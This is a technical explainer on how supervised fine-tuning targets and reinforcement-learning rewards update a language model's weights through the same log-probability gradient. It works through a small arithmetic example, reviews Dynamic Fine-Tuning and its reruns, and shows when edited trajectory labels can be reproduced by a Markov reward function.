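# When Editing Training Labels Is the Same as Changing the Reward

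## What do a reward and a supervised target each do to a policy?

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In current machine learning, it is nearly always a neural network that takes in a situation and outputs a probability for each available action. Trainers change a policy in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, they let the policy act, score the outcome with a number called a reward, and adjust the network's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In supervised learning, they supply the right action for each situation and adjust the weights to make that action more likely.

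A reward and a supervised target both change a policy's weights through the same mathematical term, multiplied by a number, although a reward scores what the policy did and a target specifies what it should do. Suppose a trainer leaves the reward function alone but edits the records, raising one episode's score or replacing a target action. Whether this in effect changes the reward depends on what "in effect" means, which takes some definitions and two short derivations to make clear.

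Developers of language models routinely use both methods on the same network. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (Lv, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) describes supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses) followed by reinforcement learning as the standard pipeline, and models described in 2026 reports were still trained this way. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, with rewards from programs that check the answer. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained specialist models in the same order, then merged more than ten of them into one student model by training it to match their output probabilities on text the student had written.

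### A small example

Suppose a language model is asked "What is 17 × 3?" and can open its reply in only three ways, each a single token (a word or piece of a word). It can guess, work through the multiplication, or decline to answer. If it guesses or works, it then writes a number and stops.

The *state* is the situation the policy faces, here the text so far. The *action* is the next token. A *trajectory* is one sequence of states and actions, from the question to the end of the reply. The *reward function* is a fixed rule that assigns numbers to what happens. In this example it gives 1 for a right number, 0 for a wong one and 0.3 for declining. The *return* is the sum of rewards from a given point to the end of the trajectory. Many tasks shrink later rewards by a discount factor for each step of delay, but here the only reward comes at the end and the return equals it.

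Suppose the model gets the number right 40% of the time when it guesses and 80% of the time when it works it out. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and following the policy afterwards. The *value* of the state is the expected return before the policy picks an action, which is the average of the Q-values weighted by the policy's probabilities. The *advantage* is the Q-value minus the value, and it measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in that state.

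| Opening | Probability | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Work | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| Decline | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

The value of the opening state is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.5. Declining always earns a positive reward but still has the lowest advantage of the three. These quantities depend on the policy as well as on the reward function. If the model became a better guesser, the Q-value of guessing would rise even with the same reward function.

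### From a reward to a change in weights

Write $\theta$ for the network's weights, $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ for the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, and $P_\theta(\tau)$ for the probability of a whole trajectory $\tau$ with return $R(\tau)$. The trainer wants to raise the expected return $J(\theta)=\sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)R(\tau)$. Its gradient, the direction in weight space in which it climbs fastest, is

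$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta P_\theta(\tau)=\sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(\tau).$$

The second equality is the log-derivative step, which uses the fact that the derivative of $\log P$ is the derivative of $P$ divided by $P$. The right-hand side is an average over trajectories that the policy produces, so a trainer can estimate it by running the policy and recording what happens.

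Now $\log P_\theta(\tau)$ is a sum of logarithms. One belongs to the starting state, some to the environment's responses and some to the policy's choices. Only the policy's choices depend on $\theta$, so the rest drop out:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

This is the policy gradient. The reward enters it only as a multiplier, so trainers don't have to differentiate the reward function, which may be a person's rating or a program that compares two strings. An action cannot affect earlier rewards, so trainers usually multiply each term by the return from that step onward. The average of that return is the Q-value.

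Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named the sampled form of this update REINFORCE and proved that its average lies along the gradient of expected reward. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved the version with Q-values for any Markov decision process, meaning an environment whose next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Changing the policy also changes which states it visits, but their theorem shows that the gradient needs no term for this effect.

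### Why a baseline is free, on average

Trainers rarely use the raw return as the multiplier. They subtract a *baseline* $b(s)$, a number that may vary with the state but not with the action sampled there. The baseline's expected contribution in any state is

$$\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

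The probabilities always add up to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero and the baseline doesn't change the average gradient. If the baseline is the value of the state, the multiplier becomes the advantage.

Subtracting a baseline changes the noise in the gradient estimate. Stanford CS 224R's *Policy Gradients*, a 2026 course lecture, uses a simulated humanoid that earns reward for forward velocity. If its four attempts in one batch are a forward fall, a stumble, a walk and a run, all four returns are positive, so without a baseline the update makes every attempt more likely, even the fall. Subtracting the batch average gives the below-average attempts negative multipliers.

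A baseline doesn't change the average update at any given weights, but it can change where training ends. Williams studied a unit that draws its output from a normal distribution and learns both the mean and the spread. When rewards are never negative and there is no baseline, the spread can shrink to zero, which ends exploration, before the mean reaches a local maximum of the reward.

### From a target action to a change in weights

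Supervised training starts from a state and a target action $a^*$ that somebody has supplied. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, $-\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid s)$, which is small when the policy already gives the target a high probability. To reduce it, the weights move along

$$+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid s),$$

which is the same term as in the policy gradient, with 1 where the return or advantage stood.

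For a network that ends in a softmax one can say exactly what this term does. Such a network computes a score $z_a$ for each action, called a logit, and sets $\pi(a)=e^{z_a}/\sum_b e^{z_b}$. Hence $\log\pi(a^*)=z_{a^*}-\log\sum_b e^{z_b}$, and differentiating with respect to the logit of any action $c$ gives

$$\frac{\partial\log\pi(a^*)}{\partial z_c}=\mathbf{1}[c=a^*]-\pi(c).$$

In words, the push on each logit is one for the target, or zero for any other option, minus that option's current probability. If the target in the arithmetic example is to work through the sum, the pushes are −0.5 for guessing, +0.7 for working and −0.2 for declining. The pushes add up to zero, and each shrinks toward zero as the target's probability approaches one. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, point out that fine-tuning therefore pushes hardest on the tokens that are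 least likely under the model, even though a token may be unlikely because the demonstration is wrong, not only because it holds new information.

The formula also holds for a rewarded action if it is multiplied by the coefficient. Williams's 1992 rule for a unit with two possible outputs had the same form, multiplying the reward by the output minus its probability and by the input. The formula also lets us check the baseline argument by hand. Averaged over the three openings, the policy gradient for their logits is −0.05, +0.09 and −0.04, both with a baseline of 0.5 and with none. But the baseline can reverse the update from a single sample. When the model declines, the raw return of 0.3 makes declining more likely, while the advantage of −0.2 makes it less likely.

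### One list of triples

Each method therefore trains the network on triples of a state, an action, and a coefficient that multiplies $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$. The Stanford lecture calls the policy gradient "Imitation gradient, but weighted by reward". A teaching note, *Behavior cloning to score-based policy gradient*, moves from behavior cloning to the policy gradient in stages. It begins with good demonstrations, adds bad ones with a label of −1, and then lets the label be any number, such as a return.

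For language models, *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes a family of methods in this form, each specified by where its examples come from and what the paper calls the gradient coefficient. The first five rows below follow its analysis. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) are two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms. The PPO entry assumes one update per batch of samples. The last two rows are forms of distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's probabilities.

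| Method | Source of the state-action pairs | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Demonstrations | 1 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Samples from the starting model | 1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong |
| Online rejection sampling | Samples from the current policy | 1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong |
| PPO | Samples from the current policy | Advantage |
| GRPO | Groups of samples from the current policy | Reward relative to the group, plus a penalty term |
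| Distillation on the teacher's text | Samples from the teacher | Teacher's probability for each candidate token |
| Distillation on the student's text | Samples from the student | Log of teacher's probability over student's |

Thinking Machines' *Cross-Entropy*, a page of documentation for the company's training service, describes the first kind of distillation, in which several triples share one state, with one triple for each candidate token. *DeepSeek-V4* attributes the second kind to earlier work, which used the log-ratio in place of the advantage in a reinforcement learning program. DeepSeek compared the full probability distributions instead, because the single-token estimate was too noisy.

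If two procedures produce the same triples for a network with the same starting weights, and feed them to the same optimiser with the same running averages of past gradients, the network changes identically. Suppose the arithmetic model samples the opening "work", then writes "51", and receives a reward of 1 with no baseline. The update contains one triple for each token, both with coefficient 1. A human demonstration consisting of those two tokens gives the same two triples, so the update is the same even though the 1 is now a convention of the loss rather than a reward. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares the two gradients for this reason, as the start of an attempt to recast supervised fine-tuning as training on a reward.

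Working software relies on the same fact. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built one trainer for every stage from pretraining to reinforcement learning. It receives token sequences with a weight on each token, and they write that "the stages differ only in the weights". Demonstration tokens get a weight of 1 and prompt tokens get 0. For reinforcement learning, the system samples several replies to a prompt and gives each correct one a weight of one over the fraction correct. If two of eight are correct, those two get 4 each and the others get 0. In Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions*, a supervised example consists of the input, the target tokens and their weights. A reinforcement learning example replaces the weights with advantages and adds the probabilities with which the tokens were sampled.

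Those sampling probabilities matter because real coefficients are more complicated than the table suggests. Once the policy differs from the version that generated the data, PPO multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the new probability to the old one, and a clipping rule sets some coefficients to zero to prevent large steps. Lv and colleagues treat both the ratio and the clipping as parts of the general formula. GRPO's penalty for straying from a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ also fits the formula. *DeepSeekMath* includes it in the coefficient as $\beta\,(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta-1)$, where $\beta$ sets its strength. Dividing by the length of the reply changes the coefficients too, so that choice has to match before two updates can be the same.

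Li and colleagues add two cautions. First, two procedures can have the same gradient but different objectives, because the trainer computes the coefficients at the current weights and holds them fixed while taking the gradient. Second, the states need as much attention as the coefficients. In fine-tuning, every state after the first contains the demonstrator's earlier tokens. A policy that writes its own text soon reaches states that no demonstration contains, and a formula that matches on actions does not add those states to the list.

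### What a label is, and how far an edit reaches

A label is the reward number, target action or preference that the trainer attaches to a recorded example. Each kind is converted into a coefficient differently, so "editing a label" can mean different things.

Editing a target action replaces the action in one triple and leaves the coefficient at 1. Changing the target from "work" to "decline" changes the push on the logits for guess, work and decline from (−0.5, +0.7, −0.2) to (−0.5, −0.3, +0.8). The new action may be one the policy would almost never have sampled on its own.

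Editing a reward leaves the recorded states and actions unchanged but changes their coefficients in the update, often more of them than the trainer intended. A reward at the end of a trajectory counts toward the return of every earlier step, so editing it changes the coefficients of all those steps. In GRPO the edit also affects other replies in the same group, because the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reply's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. For example, four replies with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0 have coefficients of about 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, before any penalty term. Raising the second reward to 1 changes all four coefficients, to 1, 1, −1 and −1.

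A preference records only that one response is better than another. It has no coefficient until a training method supplies one. Direct preference optimisation, for example, does this by pushing the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down.

### Same update, same final policy, same generalisation

Whether editing a label is the same as changing the reward depends on what has to match. The strictest standard for a single step is the *same update*, meaning that both procedures make the same change to the same starting weights. If the updates match at every step of training, the two networks stay identical. If they match at only one step, or only on average, the networks can still diverge.

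Two procedures reach the *same final policy* if their action probabilities are equal at convergence in the situations that training covers. Procedures that match early in training can still end with different policies. *DeepSeekMath* compares the two forms of rejection sampling in the table above on a model of 1.3 billion parameters. Both forms set coefficients by the same rule, but one uses samples from the starting model and the other, the online form, uses samples from the current policy. The current policy is initially the starting model, so both forms begin by drawing from the same distribution. They performed comparably on two mathematics benchmarks early in training, but the online form later pulled well ahead. Procedures with different updates can also reach the same final policy, as two runs with different baselines may. Even a single procedure can produce different final policies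 when run twice. Williams notes that a simple two-action learner of the REINFORCE type always settles on one action, and has some chance of settling on the worse one even though its average update always favours the better.

Networks have the *same generalisation* if they behave the same way outside the training data. Two networks can give identical probabilities on every multiplication question in the training set and still differ on division, where one works through the problem and the other guesses. Agreement on the training states guarantees agreement elsewhere only if the weights are also equal.

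## When does one supervised update equal one reward-driven update?

For a single step, there is always a reward that gives the same average update as the supervised one, provided the trainer can choose it after seeing the policy's current probabilities. Any table of edited coefficients is the policy gradient of some reward function, and a supervised step towards a target action can also be written as a policy gradient. But the matching reward goes out of date as soon as the weights change, and the states in a fine-tuning set are not the ones the policy would reach by itself.

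### From edited coefficients to a reward

Suppose a trainer runs the current policy, records its trajectories, and wants to multiply each term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ by a coefficient $w(s,a)$ of the trainer's own choosing. Assume for now that the coefficients average to zero under the policy in every state:

$$\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,w(s,a)=0.$$

Now pay $w(s,a)$ as the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, in episodes that end and with no discounting. Whatever state the policy is in, its expected reward for the next action is zero. The same goes for every later action, so the value $V(s)$ of every state is zero. The Q-value of an action is its immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state $s'$, and hence

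$$Q(s,a)=w(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[V(s')]=w(s,a),\qquad A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)=w(s,a).$$

The coefficient in the policy gradient is the advantage, which here is $w$, so the policy gradient under this reward is exactly the edited update.

If a state's coefficients do not average to zero, the trainer first subtracts their average. That average is a baseline, so subtracting it does not change the average update.

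In the arithmetic example, the openings guess, work and decline have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and advantages −0.1, +0.3 and −0.2. Suppose the trainer wants more declining and changes the coefficient on decline from −0.2 to +0.3. The average coefficient, weighted by probability, is now 0.1, and subtracting it from each coefficient gives −0.2, +0.2 and +0.2. The trainer leaves the coefficients on the number tokens unchanged. After a guess, these are +0.6 for a right number and −0.4 for a wrong one, and after working they are +0.2 and −0.8. In both cases their weighted average is already zero.

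If these numbers are used as rewards and summed over a whole reply, the total is 0.4 for a right answer, −0.6 for a wrong one and 0.2 for declining, whether the model guessed or worked. These totals match the original reward function with the reward for declining raised from 0.3 to 0.8 and 0.6 then subtracted from every reward. Other edits produce less familiar reward functions. For example, raising the coefficient on "work" would reward the model for working, even when its answer is wrong.

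The state's average coefficient has to be subtracted before the coefficients are used as rewards, because rewards also count towards earlier actions. For example, a coefficient of +1 on every number written after a guess, right or wrong, and 0 everywhere else has no effect on average, because it doesn't depend on which number the model writes. Used as a reward, it would make guessing worth an extra point, and the model would learn to guess. Subtracting the state's average first leaves a reward of zero, which matches the coefficient's average effect.

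### From a target action to a reward

The other direction starts from a supervised step towards $a^*$ in a given state. One can write its gradient as a sum over all actions in which only $a^*$ counts, then multiply and divide by the policy's probability:

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid s)=\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[a=a^*]}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

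The right-hand side is an average over actions sampled from the policy, so it has the form of a policy gradient. The reward is 1 divided by the policy's probability of the action if that action is the target, and 0 otherwise. *On the Generalization of SFT* bases its argument on this rewriting, and *GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same formula.

Take a policy with three actions, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and make the third the target.

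| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Supervised step on the logits | −0.7 | −0.2 | +0.9 |
| Average step, reward of 1 for the target | −0.07 | −0.02 | +0.09 |
| Average step, reward of 10 for the target | −0.7 | −0.2 | +0.9 |
| Advantage under the reward of 10 | −1 | −1 | +9 |

The policy samples the target one time in ten and learns nothing from the other draws, so with a reward of 1 its average step points the same way as the supervised step but is a tenth of the size. A reward of 10, which is 1 divided by the target's probability of 0.1, makes the two steps equal. The advantages in the last row average to zero under the policy, and they are the table $w$ that the first proof would require.

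The two updates are equal only on average. The supervised update is the same every time a trainer computes it, while the reward-driven update depends on which answer is drawn. With a reward of 10 and no baseline, it leaves the logits unchanged in nine draws out of ten and moves them by (−7, −2, +9) in the other.

Because of this difference, the supervised update stays bounded even when the inverse probability is huge. A reward of one over the target's probability is received only with that probability, so the two cancel. If the target's probability falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the matching reward rises from 10 to 1,000, but the supervised push on the target's logit rises only from 0.9 to 0.999 and can never pass 1. Li, He and colleagues make this point in an appendix, as does *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025). *On the Generalization of SFT* takes a common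 view that the inverse probability makes fine-tuning updates excessively large when the target is unlikely, and Gan and colleagues speak of gradient explosion. Explosion would be a problem for someone who sampled actions and applied the huge reward, but nobody does that in fine-tuning. The formula does show that a supervised step pushes much harder towards an unlikely target than a plain reward of 1 would.

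### Why the matching reward expires

After one supervised step of size 1 on the three logits, the probabilities are about 0.459, 0.216 and 0.325. The next supervised step is (−0.459, −0.216, +0.675), and the reward that matches it is 1 divided by 0.325, or about 3.1. Keeping the reward at 10 would make the step more than three times too large.

With a single state, that affects only the step size. In training on many examples, though, each target's probability changes at its own rate, so rewards that matched at the start soon give the examples the wrong relative weights, and the combined update points in a different direction. Rewards at one state can also affect updates at earlier states. The table (−1, −1, +9) averaged zero under the old policy but averages about 2.2 under the new one. If the trainer keeps it as a reward, any earlier action that leads to this state gets about 2.2 points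 of credit that didn't come from any supervised label.

The problem is clearer when demonstrators disagree. Suppose they chose the first of two actions 60% of the time and the second 40%. Supervised training settles when the policy copies those proportions. The matching rewards are then 0.6/0.6 and 0.4/0.4, both equal to 1, so neither action has an advantage. A fixed reward that was even slightly higher for the first action would keep raising that action's probability until the policy always took it, and a fixed reward that was equal for both would never have moved the policy towards 60/40. Requiring a reward rule to hold for every policy is therefore much stricter than requiring it to work for a single step.

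Under the matching reward, the policy's expected reward is always 1, because it is the policy's probability of the target times one over that same probability. Differentiating this expected reward as an objective, including the reward term, would therefore give a gradient of zero. Li, He and colleagues caution that the objectives differ even though the gradients match. The identity holds only while the trainer treats the reward as a constant when differentiating.

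### On-policy actions, off-policy states

In the second proof, the policy samples the action, so the action is on-policy, but the state is taken as given. That state still contains the demonstrator's earlier tokens, which the policy might rarely have written.

Treating the whole response as one action, as *On the Generalization of SFT* does in its derivation, fixes this. The policy then samples complete responses to the prompt, so the states are on-policy as well. The reward for an exact copy of the demonstration is 1 divided by the policy's probability of writing it, and the reward for any other response is 0. But the reward for a copy can be absurdly large. If the policy gives each token of a 100-token demonstration a probability of 0.8, it will write the whole text about twice in ten billion attempts, and the matching reward is about five billion. The reward is this large because it has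 to compensate for the probability of every earlier token as well as the current one.

Most researchers who compare the two kinds of training note this limit. *Similarities between policy gradient methods (PGM) in reinforcement learning (RL)* (2019) draws the same parallel between the policy gradient and the cross-entropy loss, but only for cases where actions have little or no influence on the environment. In its test case, a network decides each day whether to buy Facebook shares, sell them or do nothing, and the next day's state consists of recent price changes, which the network's trades do not affect. By contrast, every token a language model writes becomes part of its next state.

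*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) also treats fine-tuning as a policy gradient with a constant advantage of 1. It borrows PPO's clipping rule, under which a token stops contributing once its probability rises too far above its probability under a recent copy of the policy. The paper nevertheless calls the result a supervised offline objective and says it is not a policy-gradient method.

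### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues drew a practical conclusion from the inverse probability. If a supervised step hides a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(a^*\mid s)$, a trainer can cancel the fraction by multiplying the loss by $\pi_\theta(a^*\mid s)$. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, does this for each token and holds the multiplier constant during the gradient:

$$\pi_\theta(a^*\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid s)=\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a^*\mid s).$$

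The method therefore follows the gradient of the target's probability, whereas ordinary fine-tuning follows the gradient of its logarithm. The change takes one line of code and, in the three-action example, makes the step (−0.07, −0.02, +0.09), which equals the average step for a plain reward of 1.

The multiplier must stay constant during differentiation. If the software differentiated it too, the trainer would minimise $-p\log p$, where $p$ is the target's probability, and this would lower $p$ for any target with $p$ below about 0.37. The step in the example would be roughly (+0.09, +0.03, −0.12), away from the demonstrated action.

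In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five open-weight models on 100,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems from the NuminaMath-CoT dataset. They measured accuracy on five benchmarks, including the competition sets AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, and averaged it over 16 sampled answers per question.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Dynamic Fine-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
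| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 15.66 points with Dynamic Fine-Tuning and 2.09 with ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's scores on some of the harder test sets. On OlympiadBench, it reduced the score from 15.88 to 12.63, while Dynamic Fine-Tuning raised it to 27.08. Dynamic Fine-Tuning did better at all four learning rates tested, so a badly tuned comparison doesn't explain its advantage. But the training data mattered a good deal. After training on OpenR1-Math, which has better solutions, the model reached 29.16 with ordinary fine-tuning and 38.19 with Dynamic Fine-Tuning.

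The method is less like a reward-driven update than its derivation suggests. The derivation treats the whole response as one action, which implies multiplying the loss by the probability of the whole response. When Wu and colleagues tried that, the average score went from 15.92 to 15.75. The multipliers were so small that the model barely learned. The version that works multiplies the loss on each token of the demonstrator's text by that token's probability. This matches a reward of 1 for choosing the demonstrator's next token, given the demonstrator's text up to that point, which is different from a reward for getting the problem right.

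### Reruns and limits

Several groups have since tested the method, and the gains in mathematics mostly hold up. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, trained with the loss $-p$, which has the same gradient, as part of a study of 8 base models and 27 benchmarks. They found that the result depends on how strong the model already is in the subject, which they measure by the average probability it gives to the training text before fine-tuning. For mathematics, that average was 0.81 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and $-p$ did clearly better than the ordinary loss. For medical reasoning it was about 0.5, and the two losses performed almost the same. For puzzles built from text drawn in large ASCII letters, which had hardly appeared in the models' earlier training, it was about 0.01, and the ordinary loss did better.

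*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports outright failures in medicine and programming. Wu and colleagues had themselves found a failure on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people asked a search engine. The table lists these results with the mathematics reruns and a programming test by Li, He and colleagues, who trained small adapters instead of the full network.

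| Test | Reported by | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Dynamic Fine-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Li, Qiu and colleagues | 14.97 | 17.00 | 32.75 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, adapters | Li, He and colleagues | 10.15 | 15.47 | 32.81 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B, 10,000 examples | Zhu, Su and colleagues | 12.61 | 16.73 | 27.77 |
| Medicine, LLaMA-2-7B, 10,000 examples | Zhu, Su and colleagues | 31.38 | 33.37 | 29.19 |
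| Medicine, LLaMA-2-7B, 100,000 examples | Zhu, Su and colleagues | 31.38 | 35.71 | 38.06 |
| Programming, LLaMA-2-7B | Zhu, Su and colleagues | 20.3 | 26.4 | 19.8 |
| Programming, Qwen3-4B-Base, adapters | Li, He and colleagues | 39.70 | 45.72 | 40.04 |
| Factual questions | Wu and colleagues | 31.24 | 36.62 | 30.14 |

In one rerun of the mathematics comparison, Gan and colleagues found a much smaller gap. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the same collection of problems and used a partly different set of six benchmarks. Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 46.8 and Dynamic Fine-Tuning 49.7. The untrained model scored 30.16 on AMC 2023 in this study but only 19.38 in the original, so the evaluations evidently differ. Some of the original gap may therefore reflect how the researchers prompted and scored the models.

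The difference in weights explains most of the pattern. The ordinary loss pushes the target's logit by $1-p$, and Dynamic Fine-Tuning pushes it by $p(1-p)$. At $p=0.9$ the pushes are nearly equal, at 0.1 and 0.09. At $p=0.01$ they are 0.99 and 0.0099, a hundredfold difference. A model that lacks a fact gives the right token a low probability, so Dynamic Fine-Tuning teaches it that token much more weakly than the ordinary loss does. The weaker push helps if the low-probability tokens are mostly noise or arbitrary wording.

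The weights also reinforce themselves, because a token that gains probability gets a larger share of later updates. Wu and colleagues found that the token probabilities in their training text split into a very high group and a very low one, and that the lowest were largely punctuation and connecting words such as "the" and "let". *PriFT* (2026) followed the tokens of one example through training and found the same split, which ordinary fine-tuning produced only weakly. On synthetic problems, *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that the weighting narrowed the gap between training and test performance but limited the model's ability to fit complex data.

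Zhu, Su and colleagues attribute a steady drift away from the starting model to this feedback, and add a penalty for diverging from that model. The penalty raised the medical score after training on 10,000 examples from 29.19 to 42.03. But drift can't fully explain the failures, because the unpenalised method overtook ordinary fine-tuning when trained on ten times as much medical data, which gives drift more time to build up.

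An experiment by Li, Qiu and colleagues also casts doubt on the reward-based explanation of the gains. They kept the ordinary loss but left out every token the model gave a probability below 0.2. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B then scored 32.04, against 32.75 with $-p$, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 38.16 against 36.51. The remaining tokens still carry the inverse-probability reward, which ranges from 1 to 5. So leaving out low-probability tokens seems to be enough to get nearly all of the benefit, or more, without the uniform reward that motivated the method.

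The comparison with reinforcement learning doesn't determine a single correct weight either. In *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) start with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, which gives a correct response an advantage of one minus the model's success rate on that question. They replace the model's own correct responses with an expert's solution and keep that advantage as the weight, estimating it from two attempts per question. Their weight is therefore largest on questions where the model fails, while Dynamic Fine-Tuning gives the most weight to tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. The two methods don't strictly contradict each other, because one weights whole questions and the other weights single tokens. Wen and colleagues describe their formula as a surrogate, not an algebraic identity, because one expert solution stands in for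 an average over all the correct responses the model could have written.

### What a non-negative weight cannot do

None of these weights is ever negative, and in September 2026 Li, He and colleagues worked out the consequence. If a method multiplies the loss on a demonstrated token by a weight $w\ge 0$ and holds that weight fixed, it multiplies the supervised step on the logits by $w$. The step still raises the target's logit and lowers all the others, or is zero if $w=0$. In the three-action example, a weight of 0.1 gives the Dynamic Fine-Tuning step and a weight of 2 gives (−1.4, −0.4, +1.8). Only a negative weight could give (+0.7, +0.2, −0.9), the step away from the demonstrated action. If a demonstrated token is a mistake, a trainer who uses such weights can weaken its effect or remove it, but can't use that token's loss to teach against it.

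The two proofs show which rewards such training can imitate. The matching reward is $w/\pi_\theta(a^*\mid s)$, so the demonstrated action's advantage is never negative, and every other action has the same advantage, $-w$. A table of coefficients from the first proof can also give the demonstrated action a negative coefficient or favor one alternative over another. To tell whether two updates are equal, however, one has to compare their gradients and not just the signs of their coefficients, because, as Li, He and colleagues point out, subtracting a baseline gives an ordinary supervised step negative coefficients on all the other actions without changing the step.

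The result describes only the direct effect of one token's loss on that token's own logits. Because all tokens share the network's weights, an update for one token can lower the probability of a demonstrated token elsewhere. The result also doesn't cover methods that subtract a loss on tokens they classify as harmful, or methods that differentiate the weight, as the $-p\log p$ calculation illustrates.

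Li, He and colleagues built SCALE, a method that can reverse what fine-tuning has taught. They first train an adapter with the ordinary loss and freeze it. Then they train small gates that multiply the adapter's contribution by a number, which may be negative or greater than 1, for each token and module. They train the gates only to make the model's predictions more certain, without target answers. On the five mathematics benchmarks, SCALE averaged 37.84 with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, against 32.81 for Dynamic Fine-Tuning. The averages were 43.60 and 37.52 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and 36.57 and 34.66 with Qwen3-4B-Base.

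These margins somewhat overstate SCALE's advantage, because the researchers tried 42 ranges for the gates and reported the one that scored best on the test benchmarks. Blocking negative multipliers at test time lowered the smaller Qwen model's score by about 17 points, so reversal does matter to the finished models. But allowing reversal was not enough to produce the gain. Gates trained with the ordinary supervised loss on the same frozen adapter scored only 16.17, compared with 15.47 for the adapter alone.

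## Which sets of edited labels can a single reward function reproduce?

A reward function that matches the edited labels for one update stops matching them as the policy changes, so replacing the labels requires a reward function that works throughout training. Whether one exists depends mostly on what the state contains. Every set of trajectory labels has a matching reward function if the state holds the whole history, as a language model's does, but some sets have none if the state leaves out earlier steps. For labels on single steps, editing the labels is the same as editing the reward if the learner keeps a separate entry for each state and action. This equivalence can fail for a neural network, which keeps no such entries.

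### A table with no matching reward

Suppose a policy takes action 1 or action 2 in the first state, and both lead to the same second state. There it again takes action 1 or action 2, and the episode ends. A trainer gives each of the four possible trajectories a label $G(i,j)$, where $i$ is the first action and $j$ the second.

A *Markov reward function* looks only at the current state, the action and the next state. It can pay $r_1(i)$ for the first action and $r_2(j)$ for the second, but $r_2$ cannot depend on $i$, because the second state is the same either way. Without discounting, the return is $r_1(i)+r_2(j)$, and so any labels that come from such a function satisfy

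$$G(1,1)+G(2,2)=G(1,2)+G(2,1),$$

since both sides add up the same four rewards. The converse holds too. If the labels satisfy this equation, then $r_1(i)=G(i,1)$ and $r_2(j)=G(1,j)-G(1,1)$ reproduce all four.

Now let the trainer reward only "mixed" trajectories, those that use each action once.

| | Second action 1 | Second action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First action 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First action 2 | 1 | 0 |

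The left side of the equation is 0 and the right side is 2, so no Markov reward function produces this table. The least-squares fit gives every trajectory a return of 0.5, so the policy would learn nothing from it.

Less contrived edits also fail. If the original reward is 1 for each use of action 2, the returns are 0, 1, 1 and 2. Raising the last label to 3 breaks the equation. So does taking the square root of every label, which a trainer might do to make the policy cautious, since it shrinks large returns more than small ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show more generally that a Markov reward function cannot express an increasing transformation of the returns other than rescaling them and adding a constant. It therefore cannot in general express a preference for a guaranteed return of 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing.

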